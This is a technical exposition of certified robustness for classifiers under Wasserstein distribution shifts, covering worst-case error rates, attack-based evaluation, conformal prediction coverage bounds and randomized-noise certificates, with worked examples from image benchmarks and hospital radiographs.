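For the constant predictor, J and K are both 1, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 1, which is exact. The bound can also be very loose. A model that predicts x makes no errors under either distribution, but the bound on its expected loss is still 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. The bound adds the effects of changing predictions and changing labels, even though these cancel when the predictions follow the labels.

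The better repair depends on the expected shift. If a new scanner changes the images of the same patients, their labels stay the same, so a label-preserving cost describes the shift well. If the hospital serves different patients, the new images have their own labels, so the second repair fits better. But K is a property of the disease and the labelling rule, so nobody can calculate it from the network, and old labelled data provide evidence about it only for the kinds of image they contain.

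## Finding the worst-case error rate in the ball

The Lipschitz bound can't limit an error rate, because each example's error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. The worst-case error rate depends on how far the examples are from that boundary. If half of a hospital's radiographs were 0.001 away from it, an average movement of 0.0005 could raise the error rate by 50 percentage points. If every radiograph were at least 1 away, the same movement could raise it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

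### Moving the nearest examples first

With a label-preserving cost, an example's distance to misclassification is the distance from its input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong for the same label, or zero if the model already gets the example wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show how to calculate the worst-case error rate exactly from these distances.

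Suppose P gives probability pᵢ to example i, whose distance to misclassification is mᵢ. Let vᵢ be the part of that probability that a coupling moves to, or leaves at, misclassified inputs. It can't exceed pᵢ, and each unit of it costs at least mᵢ. The worst-case error rate is therefore the solution of this problem:

maximize Σ vᵢ subject to Σ mᵢvᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ pᵢ.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be split. The best plan starts with the examples closest to a misclassified input and moves each one's probability to the nearest such input until the budget ε runs out. Moving the same amount of probability from a farther example would use more of the budget for the same increase in errors.

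Take ten examples with probability 0.1 each and distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The model already gets the first one wrong. With a radius of 0.06, the budget pays for three more:

| Distance of the example moved | Cost | Total cost | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None moved | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 40% |

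The worst-case error rate is 40%. With a radius of 0.04, the budget would run out after a third of the last example's probability had been moved, and the error rate would be 33.3%.

In the W∞ ball of radius 0.06, no example can move farther than 0.06, so the error rate stays at 10%. In the W2 ball, the same plan with squared distances and a budget of 0.06² gives an error rate of 26.5%. Chu's concave certificate also applies to error counts, but it treats every example as if it were as close to the boundary as the nearest correct one, so its upper bound on the error rate here is 70%.

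### Checking the answer with the dual formula

For error counts, the general dual formula becomes

worst-case error = inf over t > 0 of { tε + E_P max(0, 1 − t · m(X)) },

where m(X) is the distance to misclassification. With t = 1/0.3, the first term is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. The examples at distances 0, 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the second term and the others contribute nothing, so its average over the ten examples is also 0.2. The total is 0.4. Since every t gives an upper limit and the plan in the table reaches 40%, the answer is exact.

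The formula replaces the error indicator's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, max(0, 1 − t · m(x)), which equals 1 at every misclassified input and falls to zero where m(x) reaches 1/t. The ramp is never below the error indicator, so the error rate under Q is at most the ramp's average under Q. Because the ramp has Lipschitz constant at most t, that average is at most its average under P plus tε. A larger t makes the ramp steeper, so it counts fewer correct examples as partly wrong, but it also increases the tε term. In the example, t = 5 gives a bound of 45% and t = 1 gives 51%, both valid but looser than 40%.

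The ramp also makes it easy to allow for sampling error, because its values lie between 0 and 1. If a user fixes t before testing the model on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the limit for 95% confidence.

### From an acceptable error rate to a radius

A hospital may know the highest error rate ρ it can accept and want the largest radius ε that keeps the worst-case error rate within that limit. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error rate is at most ρ exactly when ε is at most ρ times the average distance of the nearest fraction ρ of the examples. (In finance, an average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk.) The nearest 40% of the ten examples have an average distance of 0.15, which gives the radius used above, 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. A hospital that could accept only 20% errors would get a radius of 0.2 × 0.05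 = 0.01.

At very small radii, only the correctly classified example nearest the decision boundary matters. Its distance from the boundary is the classifier's margin, and the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus ε divided by the margin. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on ten equally weighted examples, but one has a margin of 0.1 and the other a margin of 0.5. At a radius of 0.01, their worst-case error rates are 10% and 2%. If each example could instead move by at most 0.01, both rates would be zero, which would give no reason to prefer the second classifier. For a small enough radius, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors.

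For a linear classifier, each distance is the absolute value of the example's score divided by a norm of the weights. For l1 cost, that norm is the largest absolute weight. Suppose a model predicts edema when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is positive, and an edema case scores 0.6. The case is 0.6/2 = 0.3 from misclassification in the l1 norm, 0.26 in the l2 norm and 0.17 in the maximum norm.

Training a linear classifier to minimize its worst-case error rate amounts to minimizing the average of the ramp plus ε times the same norm of the weights. Each example adds at most 1 to the sum of the ramps, however badly the model misclassifies it. The more common hinge loss grows without limit, so a few mislabelled examples can distort the result, and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments the ramp gave better results with such examples. The ramp makes the problem nonconvex, so training could stop at a poor local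 minimum, but standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution.

### What bounds on the distances prove

For a deep network, the exact distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one is usually too hard to compute. Any misclassified input found by a search gives an upper limit on that distance, and a proof that the network's prediction can't change within some radius gives a lower limit. The same budget calculation turns upper limits on distance into lower limits on the worst-case error rate, and vice versa.

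Suppose that, for each of the ten examples, a search finds a misclassified input twice as far away as the nearest one. The budget of 0.06 is then enough to move two examples instead of three, and the calculated error rate is 30%. If a proof establishes only half of each true distance, the budget appears to be enough to move four examples and a sixth of another, and the calculated rate is 52%. The true rate, 40%, must lie between the two, and only the upper bound of 52% is a certificate.

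An attack is a program that searches for damaging inputs. It constructs one distribution in the ball and measures the model's accuracy on it. Because the model could be less accurate on another distribution in the ball, this measurement gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any distribution in the ball.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, built such an attack for W1, W2 and W∞ balls. It keeps labels fixed and has two stages:

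1. For each correctly classified image, the program picks the wrong labels with the highest scores. For each of them it moves the image in small steps that raise the wrong label's score relative to the right one. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, the program repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified image close to the boundary.
2. A linear program divides each image's probability between the original and the misclassified versions, so as to cause the most errors within the budget.

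The second stage applies the budget allocation from the ten-example calculation to thousands of images. Earlier attacks moved all of an image's probability to a single altered version.

Le and colleagues tested 18 public models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The ground cost was the maximum norm, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore allows every colour value in every image to change by eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the tested searches found for four of the models:

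| Model and data | Radius | Original accuracy | W∞ ball | W2 ball | W1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 withstood the W∞ attack, which can move each image by up to 8/255, on more than half of the test images. A W1 attack only has to keep the average movement within 8/255, so it can leave alone the 15% of images that the model already gets wrong, move those near the decision boundary slightly, and move the rest further. To reduce accuracy from 84.59% to 12.89%, it had to change the model's answer on 71.7% of the images. If no other images move, these can move by 11.2/255 on average, only 40% more than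 the W∞ limit.

A model's robustness in one ball also does not reliably predict its robustness in another. For two of the CIFAR-10 models, both with the WRN-28-10 architecture, the lowest accuracies found were 67.84% and 65.84% in the W∞ ball, and 22.12% and 27.69% in the W1 ball. The second model therefore looked less robust than the first in the W∞ ball but more robust in the W1 ball.

The measured worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the search method. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in the W1 ball, six methods left accuracies between 12.89% and 24.80%. Le and colleagues' search gave the lowest figure, but on CIFAR-100 it left 2.03% while another method reduced accuracy to zero. The allocation of probability also matters. In the W2 ball, an earlier attack reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.71%. The same search reduced it to 31.42% once the program added larger movements, refined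 the misclassified images and optimized how to divide the probability.

These accuracies are for the most damaging distributions the searches could construct, and they don't predict how the models would perform on photographs from a new camera.

### Why cross-entropy can rank models wrongly

Error counts are hard to optimize, so researchers often train and compare models by worst-case cross-entropy instead. The cross-entropy on a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Le and colleagues prove that models ranked by worst-case cross-entropy can be in the reverse order of their ranking by worst-case error, even when both are calculated exactly.

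For example, suppose P puts all its probability on one input, there are two possible labels, and the radius is 0.09. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at distances below 0.1 from that input, and a probability of 0.49 elsewhere. Model B gives it a probability of 0.51 everywhere.

| | Worst-case error | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.643 |
| Model B | 0% | 0.673 |

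The budget is enough to move 90% of the probability a distance of 0.1, to where A is wrong. A's cross-entropy is then 0.1 × 0.010 + 0.9 × 0.713 = 0.643. B is always right but with low confidence, so its cross-entropy is 0.673 everywhere. A has the lower cross-entropy despite its errors because cross-entropy is only slightly higher for a narrow error than for a narrow success, and A's confidence on the 10% that stays in place lowers its average.

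By the theorem, such a pair of models exists at every positive radius and for every order from W1 to W∞. One model can have zero worst-case error and the other a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired, even though the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. The same holds for the hinge loss and other common losses based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong one. By a second theorem, a loss always preserves the ranking by worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant that may depend on the label.

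The theorems allow any measurable scoring function, including artificial ones like A, so they don't show how often the ranking is wrong in practice. Le and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with eight other real CIFAR-10 models. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 in all three balls. Those figures come from attacks, so the exact worst-case rankings might differ. A further experiment produced complete reversals, with one model always right and the other always wrong, but on single images the researchers had selected for the purpose.

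Cross-entropy can still provide a valid certificate for the error rate. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. This bound is 93% for A, close to the true 90%, but 97% for B, which makes no errors. Limits on the error rate calculated from distances to misclassification are therefore a better basis for choosing between the two models.

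### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction raises the same difficulty, because each of its prediction sets either contains the true answer or misses it. The sets are meant to contain the answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To build them, the user calculates a score, usually the absolute prediction error, for each labelled calibration example and finds a threshold τ that 90% of the scores don't exceed. With this score, the prediction set for a new input contains every answer within τ of the model's prediction. If the new data have the same distribution as the calibration data, the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true answer, is about 90%. After a shift, the coverage is the share of new scores that are at most τ.

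For a given W1 distance, raising the scores just below the threshold reduces coverage the most. Suppose the calibration scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so τ = 0.9. Raising all the scores between 0.8 and 0.9 to just above 0.9 moves a tenth of the probability by an average of 0.05. The W1 distance between the old and new scores is about 0.005, and coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

This calculation depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. If every calibration score were exactly 0.9, raising each by 0.001 would reduce coverage from 100% to zero at a W1 of only 0.001. A guarantee therefore needs a limit L on the density of the calibration scores, meaning that an interval of length s contains at most a share L · s of them. Xu and colleagues use the resulting bound:

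coverage gap ≤ √(2 · L · W1).

The gap is the difference at τ between the two cumulative distribution curves, and W1 is the area between the curves. Suppose coverage has fallen by g. To the left of τ, the calibration curve falls at a rate of at most L, and the new curve never rises above its value at τ. The area between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height g and width g/L. So W1 is at least g²/(2L), which rearranges to the bound. If coverage has risen instead, the triangle lies to the right of τ. In the uniform example L is 1, so the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, and the shift above can bring the coverage loss arbitrarily close to this value.

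Because of the square root, halving the possible gap requires reducing the W1 distance to a quarter. The bound also applies to a ball around the original data. If labels stay fixed and the model's prediction has Lipschitz constant κ, the absolute error changes by at most κ per unit of movement, so shifting the data by a W1 distance of ε shifts the scores by a W1 distance of at most κε. With κ = 2 and uniform scores, a radius of 0.0025 is enough for the bound to allow a loss of 10 percentage points.

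A user can compensate for a shift by calibrating to a higher coverage level. If the scores may shift by a W1 of 0.00125, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points. Calibrating at 95% instead of 90% therefore keeps coverage at 90% or more, and in the uniform example it raises τ from 0.90 to 0.95. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that a Lévy–Prokhorov ball needs no density limit, because its two parameters translate directly into a higher level and a higher threshold.

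The bound on the average gap over all possible coverage levels has no square root. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, prove that this average is at most W1 times the maximum density of the calibration scores. In the uniform example, the average gap is at most 0.5 percentage points but the gap at the 90% level is 10 points, so a small average doesn't rule out a large loss of coverage at the level someone uses.

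For classifiers, Correia and Louizos avoid needing labelled new data by calculating the score of every possible label. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest, so the distributions of these two extremes give a valid bound on the average gap, even if the labelling rule has changed. The bound can be loose because it allows for any label. They use it mainly as a training objective, giving more weight to the calibration examples that reduce it. A second version replaces the extremes with the scores of random labels and of labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It worked well in their tests, but it isn't guaranteed to be a bound.

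Xu and colleagues also use W1 as a training objective. Their method gives calibration examples more weight where the new inputs are more common, and penalizes the W1 distance between score distributions during training. They tested it on the six airfoil, traffic and epidemic datasets from their comparison of distance measures. The test data were random mixtures of the training sources, and the target coverage ranged from 10% to 90%. The average coverage gap fell to 3.2 percentage points, and the prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those from a method designed for the worst possible mixture. The sets were larger than those from ordinary conformal prediction because the penalty makes the predictions less accurate. The 3.2 points are a measured average, so a new mixture could have a larger gap, whereas the worst-case method guarantees coverage for every mixture.

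Correct overall coverage can also hide failures on particular inputs. If 20% of radiographs are blurred, prediction sets that cover 98% of the clear ones and 58% of the blurred ones still have 90% coverage overall. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the square-root bound to each input separately, using the W1 distance between the old and new distributions of the answer at that input. The paper's bound on the average coverage gap across inputs includes a constant that doesn't vanish when the shift does. With L = 1 and the absolute error as the score, it allows an average gap of 35 percentage points even if nothing has changed. Jensen's inequality removes the constant and limits the average gap to √(2 · L · W), where W is the average of the W1 distances at the individual inputs.

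## Guaranteeing accuracy by adding noise to the inputs

For a deep network, the global Lipschitz constant is usually too large to give a useful certificate, and the distances to misclassification are too hard to compute. In *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems by building a new model that adds random noise to each input before passing it to the original network. The bound on how much accuracy this model can lose within a Wasserstein ball depends only on the noise and the ball's radius, not on the network.

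### The procedure

To classify an input, the user draws one noisy version of it and runs the network once on that version, so a prediction takes no more network passes than before. Certifying the accuracy takes five steps:

1. Choose a label-preserving ground cost, so that only inputs can move.
2. Choose the noise and find a curve ψ for it. If two inputs are a distance t apart, the total variation between the distributions of their noisy versions must be at most ψ(t). The curve must be concave and must never fall as t grows.
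3. Draw labelled examples from P, add noise to each one once, and count the network's correct answers.
4. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit on the noised model's accuracy under P.
5. Subtract ψ(ε).

The result is a lower limit on the noised model's accuracy under every distribution in the ball of radius ε around P. For step 4, Kumar and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. If the network gets 90,000 of 100,000 independent noisy examples right, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 89.7% with 99.9% confidence. Subtracting ψ(ε) = 0.1 gives a certificate of 79.7%.

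### Why the accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε)

Let h(x, y) be 1 if the network's answer on input x matches the label y, and 0 if it does not. Let h̄(x, y) be the average of h over the noisy versions of x, so that the noised model's accuracy under P is E_P h̄. The theorem states that, if W1(P, Q) ≤ ε, then

|E_P h̄ − E_Q h̄| ≤ ψ(ε).

The proof goes as follows:

1. By the definition of W1, some coupling of P and Q has an average cost of at most ε + η, where η is a small positive number. Take such a coupling.
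2. The two labels in a pair agree with probability one. If pairs with different labels had any positive probability, their infinite cost would make the average infinite.
3. For a pair (x, y) and (x′, y), the same function scores the noisy versions of x and x′, and its values lie between 0 and 1. Its average can therefore differ between the two noise distributions by at most their total variation, so |h̄(x, y) − h̄(x′, y)| ≤ ψ(d(x, x′)).
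4. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is at most the average of ψ(d(x, x′)). Since ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality limits this to ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε + η).
5. Let η shrink to zero. A concave curve has no jumps at positive distances, so the limit is ψ(ε).

The proof works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a predicted region of an image and the true one.

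At one point the paper calls ψ convex, but step 4 fails for a convex curve. Suppose ψ(t) were t² for distances up to 1, and half the inputs moved by 1 while the rest did not move. The average of ψ would be 0.5, but ψ of the average distance would be 0.25.

The noise is essential because, without it, the total variation between two different inputs is 1 however close they are. ψ would then equal 1 at every positive distance, and the certificate would give no useful bound. The curve ψ depends only on the noise, whereas for Chu's concave certificate the user has to work out the curve from the network.

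### Uniform noise with l1 cost

Suppose the noise adds an independent random number between 0 and a to each coordinate. On a line, the noisy versions of two inputs a distance t apart are spread evenly over two intervals of length a, which overlap on a length of a − t. Their total variation is t/a until the intervals separate, and 1 after that. With several coordinates it is at most the l1 distance divided by a, so

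ψ(t) = min(t/a, 1).

With a = 12 and ε = 1.2, ψ(ε) is 0.1. A noised model that is 90% accurate under P is therefore at least 80% accurate on every distribution in the ball.

Very different shifts fit within this budget. If every input moves by 1.2 along one coordinate, the noise distributions around its old and new positions still overlap by 90%. If instead a tenth of the inputs move by 12 and the others stay put, the overlap is zero for those that move. In either case, accuracy can fall by up to 10 percentage points. Moving every input by 0.6 along each of two coordinates lowers this limit to 9.75 points, because the overlap is then 0.95² = 90.25%.

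### Gaussian noise with l2 cost

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the curve is

ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is 2 × 0.5987 − 1 = 0.197, so the accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points. Doubling σ reduces the limit to 9.9 points. Both limits also hold for the l1 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the l2 ball.

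No smaller limit that depends only on σ and ε would be valid. Suppose every input lies at 0 on a line, and the network is right below 0.25 and wrong above it. With σ = 1, the noised model is right 59.87% of the time. If every input moves to 0.5, the model is right only 40.13% of the time, so its accuracy falls by exactly ψ(0.5).

### Adding noise to colours instead of pixels

Noise on individual pixels offers little protection against a change to the whole image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Raising every value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image an l2 distance of 5.5. With σ = 1, ψ(5.5) is above 0.99, so the certificate would allow almost any loss of accuracy.

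Kumar and colleagues therefore also add noise to the parameters of a transformation, and use the size of the transformation as the ground cost. Their colour shift multiplies the three channels by powers of two, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1 and no value is cut off at the maximum. For example, the parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red, halve the green and leave the blue unchanged before the rescaling.

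The method requires the parameters of successive changes to add. Suppose x′ is x after a change of θ. Changing x′ by a random δ then gives the same image as changing x by θ + δ, so the noisy versions of x and x′ come from applying the same function to δ and θ + δ, respectively. Applying the same function to both can't increase the total variation distance between their distributions, so a curve ψ that is valid for the parameters is also valid for the images.

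### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and with the smaller ResNet-20 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Certifying a trained network with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing, so those samples must include the same images several times with new noise. Repeats average out the noise but add no new images. A confidence limit that also covers new images should be based on the number of distinct images, not the number of noisy copies. For 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for 100,000 independent samples.

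For shifts in hue, which rotate all the colours of an image around the colour wheel by the same angle, the certified accuracy was 87.9% at every radius. The noise here is a random rotation, with all angles equally likely. A rotated image and its original then have the same distribution of noisy versions, so ψ is zero at every finite distance and there is nothing to subtract.

For colour shifts, a different kind of noise gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% at every radius. This noise rescales one randomly chosen channel (red, green or blue) so that its largest value is 1, and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling cancels. In both cases the noise removes the information that the shift can change, so the network has to recognize objects without it.

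Strong Gaussian noise on the colour parameters works in much the same way. One comparison used σ = 10. The largest of the three random exponents then exceeds the next by 8.5 on average, which is a factor of about 350 because the parameters are exponents of two. Most noisy images therefore show little more than one channel. The certificate does fall with the radius here, but slowly. A shift that doubles the red in every image has a distance of at most 1, and ψ(1) is 0.04.

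The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on shifted images. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, that these shifts were random, so a deliberate attack could reduce the ordinary network's accuracy further. For small shifts, the certificates were also close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise but tested without it. Against random shifts, training with noise may therefore be enough protection, and the main benefit of also adding noise at test time is that the accuracy can be guaranteed.

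### An attack with an average budget

The certificate also covers deliberate attacks. If an attacker changes images by an average l2 distance of at most ε and keeps their labels the same, the attacked distribution lies in the W1 ball of radius ε.

Kumar and colleagues attacked an ordinary network by searching for a small change to each image that made the network misclassify it, and applying the change only if it was shorter than a threshold. This reserves the budget for the images that are easiest to attack, much like the knapsack plan for the worst-case error rate. The noised model's certified accuracy was far higher than the ordinary network's measured accuracy under this attack.

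The noised model is harder to attack, because a change to an image can make an error more likely but can't guarantee one. For each image, the attack tried 16 sizes of change, from 1/8 to 2. It used the largest size that raised the error rate by more than a set amount per unit of distance, or left the image unchanged if none did. It chose the size using 100 draws of noise and measured the accuracy on 100 new draws. Reusing the first 100 would have exaggerated the damage, since the chosen size might work especially well on those draws.

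The noise must be new for each prediction, and the attacker must not know it in advance. An attacker who knew it would in effect be attacking a network without noise, and the theorem would not apply.

### A limit on "unlearnable" datasets

Some people alter data before releasing them so that others can't train useful models on them. Huang and colleagues (2021) do this by changing images slightly so that the training loss is easy to reduce. A network trained on the altered images does well on other altered images but badly on clean ones. Someone could use this to protect personal photographs, or to sell a useless classifier that looks good on the validation data supplied with it.

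If each altered image is within distance ε of its original, the W1 distance between the altered and clean distributions is at most ε. The theorem also applies with the two distributions swapped, so the noised model's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on altered ones minus ψ(ε). With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, ψ(ε) is again 0.197. A noised model that gets 70% of altered images right would get at least 50.3% of clean ones right, before allowing for sampling error.

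This prevents a noised model from being accurate on altered data while learning nothing that works on clean data. The alterations can still make the model inaccurate on both. In the experiments, noised models were about as accurate on altered images as on clean ones, but the earlier version of the paper reports that their overall accuracy fell substantially.

The test also required a change to Huang and colleagues' method, which alters all the images together while training a network on them. This makes the altered images depend on each other, so accuracy on a validation set doesn't give a valid confidence limit. Kumar and colleagues instead trained a network on 20,000 images, discarded those images, and used the fixed network to alter the others one at a time, as a camera with built-in protection might.

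*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) considers the problem from the perspective of the person releasing the data. It adds noise to a model's parameters instead of its inputs, and certifies an upper limit on the clean accuracy of models with similar parameters. For an altered set of film-review sentences, the limit was 61% at a parameter distance of 1, while the accuracy at distance zero was 52%. Stronger noise extends the certified distance but loosens the limit. A model trained differently, for example with input noise, may lie outside that distance.

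### What the certificate doesn't cover

The guarantee applies only to the noised model, so a hospital that certified a classifier with noise and then switched the noise off to gain accuracy would lose the guarantee. Stronger noise makes ψ smaller but usually makes the inputs harder to classify, so the user has to find the noise level that gives the highest certified accuracy at the intended radius.

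The guarantee also doesn't show which predictions are right. A certified accuracy of 80% could mean that the model always gets the same 80% of radiographs right, or that it gets each one right 80% of the time. In the second case, the same radiograph could get different answers on different days.

Taking a vote over many noisy copies of an input would make the answers more consistent, but the certificate wouldn't apply to the vote. In the Gaussian example, the answer from a single noisy copy is right 59.87% of the time before the shift and 40.13% after it. A vote over thousands of copies would almost always be right before the shift and almost always wrong after it.

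Finally, the chosen transformation must be able to produce the shift. The 87.9% certificate for hue doesn't apply if the new camera also blurs the images slightly, because no rotation of the colours produces blur, so the distance is infinite. Kumar and colleagues accept that fixed distances may not suit more complex shifts, and the earlier version mentions weather patterns and facial expressions as harder cases. They suggest learning the transformations from data.

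### Prediction sets from one noisy sample

Later work uses a single noisy pass for other kinds of guarantee. It relies on a more precise limit for Gaussian noise that accounts for the noised model's initial accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains this limit by converting the noised model's probability p of a correct answer into Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the standard normal scale with probability p below it. For any network, this value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. With σ = 1 and p = 90%, moving the input by 0.5 can lower the value from 1.28 to 0.78 at worst, which corresponds to a probability of 78.3%. Subtracting ψ(0.5) from p would give only 70.3%.

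*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) applies this limit to the coverage of prediction sets. The method adds noise once to each calibration example and once to each new input. If an attacker can move every input by up to half of σ, sets calibrated for 90% coverage keep at least 78.3% coverage. Calibrating for 96.3% keeps coverage at 90% or more. Subtracting ψ instead would guarantee only 80.3%, even for sets with 100% coverage.

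On ImageNet, their sets were about as large as those from an earlier method that needed 64 to 128 passes per image. With a large model, 5,000 images took under 3 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for the earlier method with 128 passes. But the set for a given image varies more from one draw of noise to the next.

The 78.3% limit holds if no input moves farther than the radius, but it can fail if only the average distance is limited. Suppose 40% of the inputs lie at 0 on a line and 60% lie at −100, all with the same label. The network classifies inputs correctly when they are below 0.674, and the noise has σ = 1. The noised model gets 75% of the first group and practically all of the second group right, so its accuracy is 90%. Moving each input in the first group by 1.25 gives an average distance of 0.5 over all inputs and lowers the first group's accuracy to 28%. Overall accuracy falls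 to 71.3%, which is below 78.3% but still above the 70.3% that Kumar and colleagues' theorem guarantees. The example also shows that, for this accuracy and radius, their guarantee can't be raised by more than about one point without further assumptions.

### Cheaper approval of single predictions

Randomized smoothing is the standard way to certify a single prediction with noise. It takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and proves that no change up to a fixed size can alter the result, which can take 2,000 passes per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run this test on only 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. They then approve or reject each new image after one noisy pass. An approval is false if an attack has changed the image's prediction. The method keeps the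 average rate of false approvals at or below a chosen level, here 5%.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where the radius is the largest l2 change to any image:

| Radius | Certified by randomized smoothing | Approved after one noisy pass | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
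| 0.75 | 45.5% | No result | No result |

The method has to allow for attacks when it sets the threshold, and this requirement becomes very demanding at larger radii. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% under attack, it must keep the failure rate on noisy calibration images below 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and below 0.08% at 0.75. Its formula also counts one extra failure as a precaution. With 500 calibration images, that failure alone amounts to 0.2%, so no threshold can qualify at a radius of 0.75.

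Choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes per image instead of 2,000. A user can also run the slower test on every image that the faster one rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this raises the share of approved images to 72.4% but takes an average of 829 passes.

The experiments also show how much the noise can reduce accuracy. The 2025 paper describes a large image classifier that correctly classifies 88.6% of ImageNet validation images without noise. The 2026 paper uses the same type of classifier, but adds noise with σ = 0.5 and uses a second network to remove some of it before classification. Even at a radius of zero, randomized smoothing both certified and correctly classified only 59.4% of the images.

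The 5% limit is an average over images, so the rate can exceed 5% for a rare class. The limit holds only if the images, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The method therefore suits small changes to each image at a hospital whose patients stay similar. If the patients change, the hospital has to reset the threshold by running the compute-intensive test on some recent images, which don't need labels.
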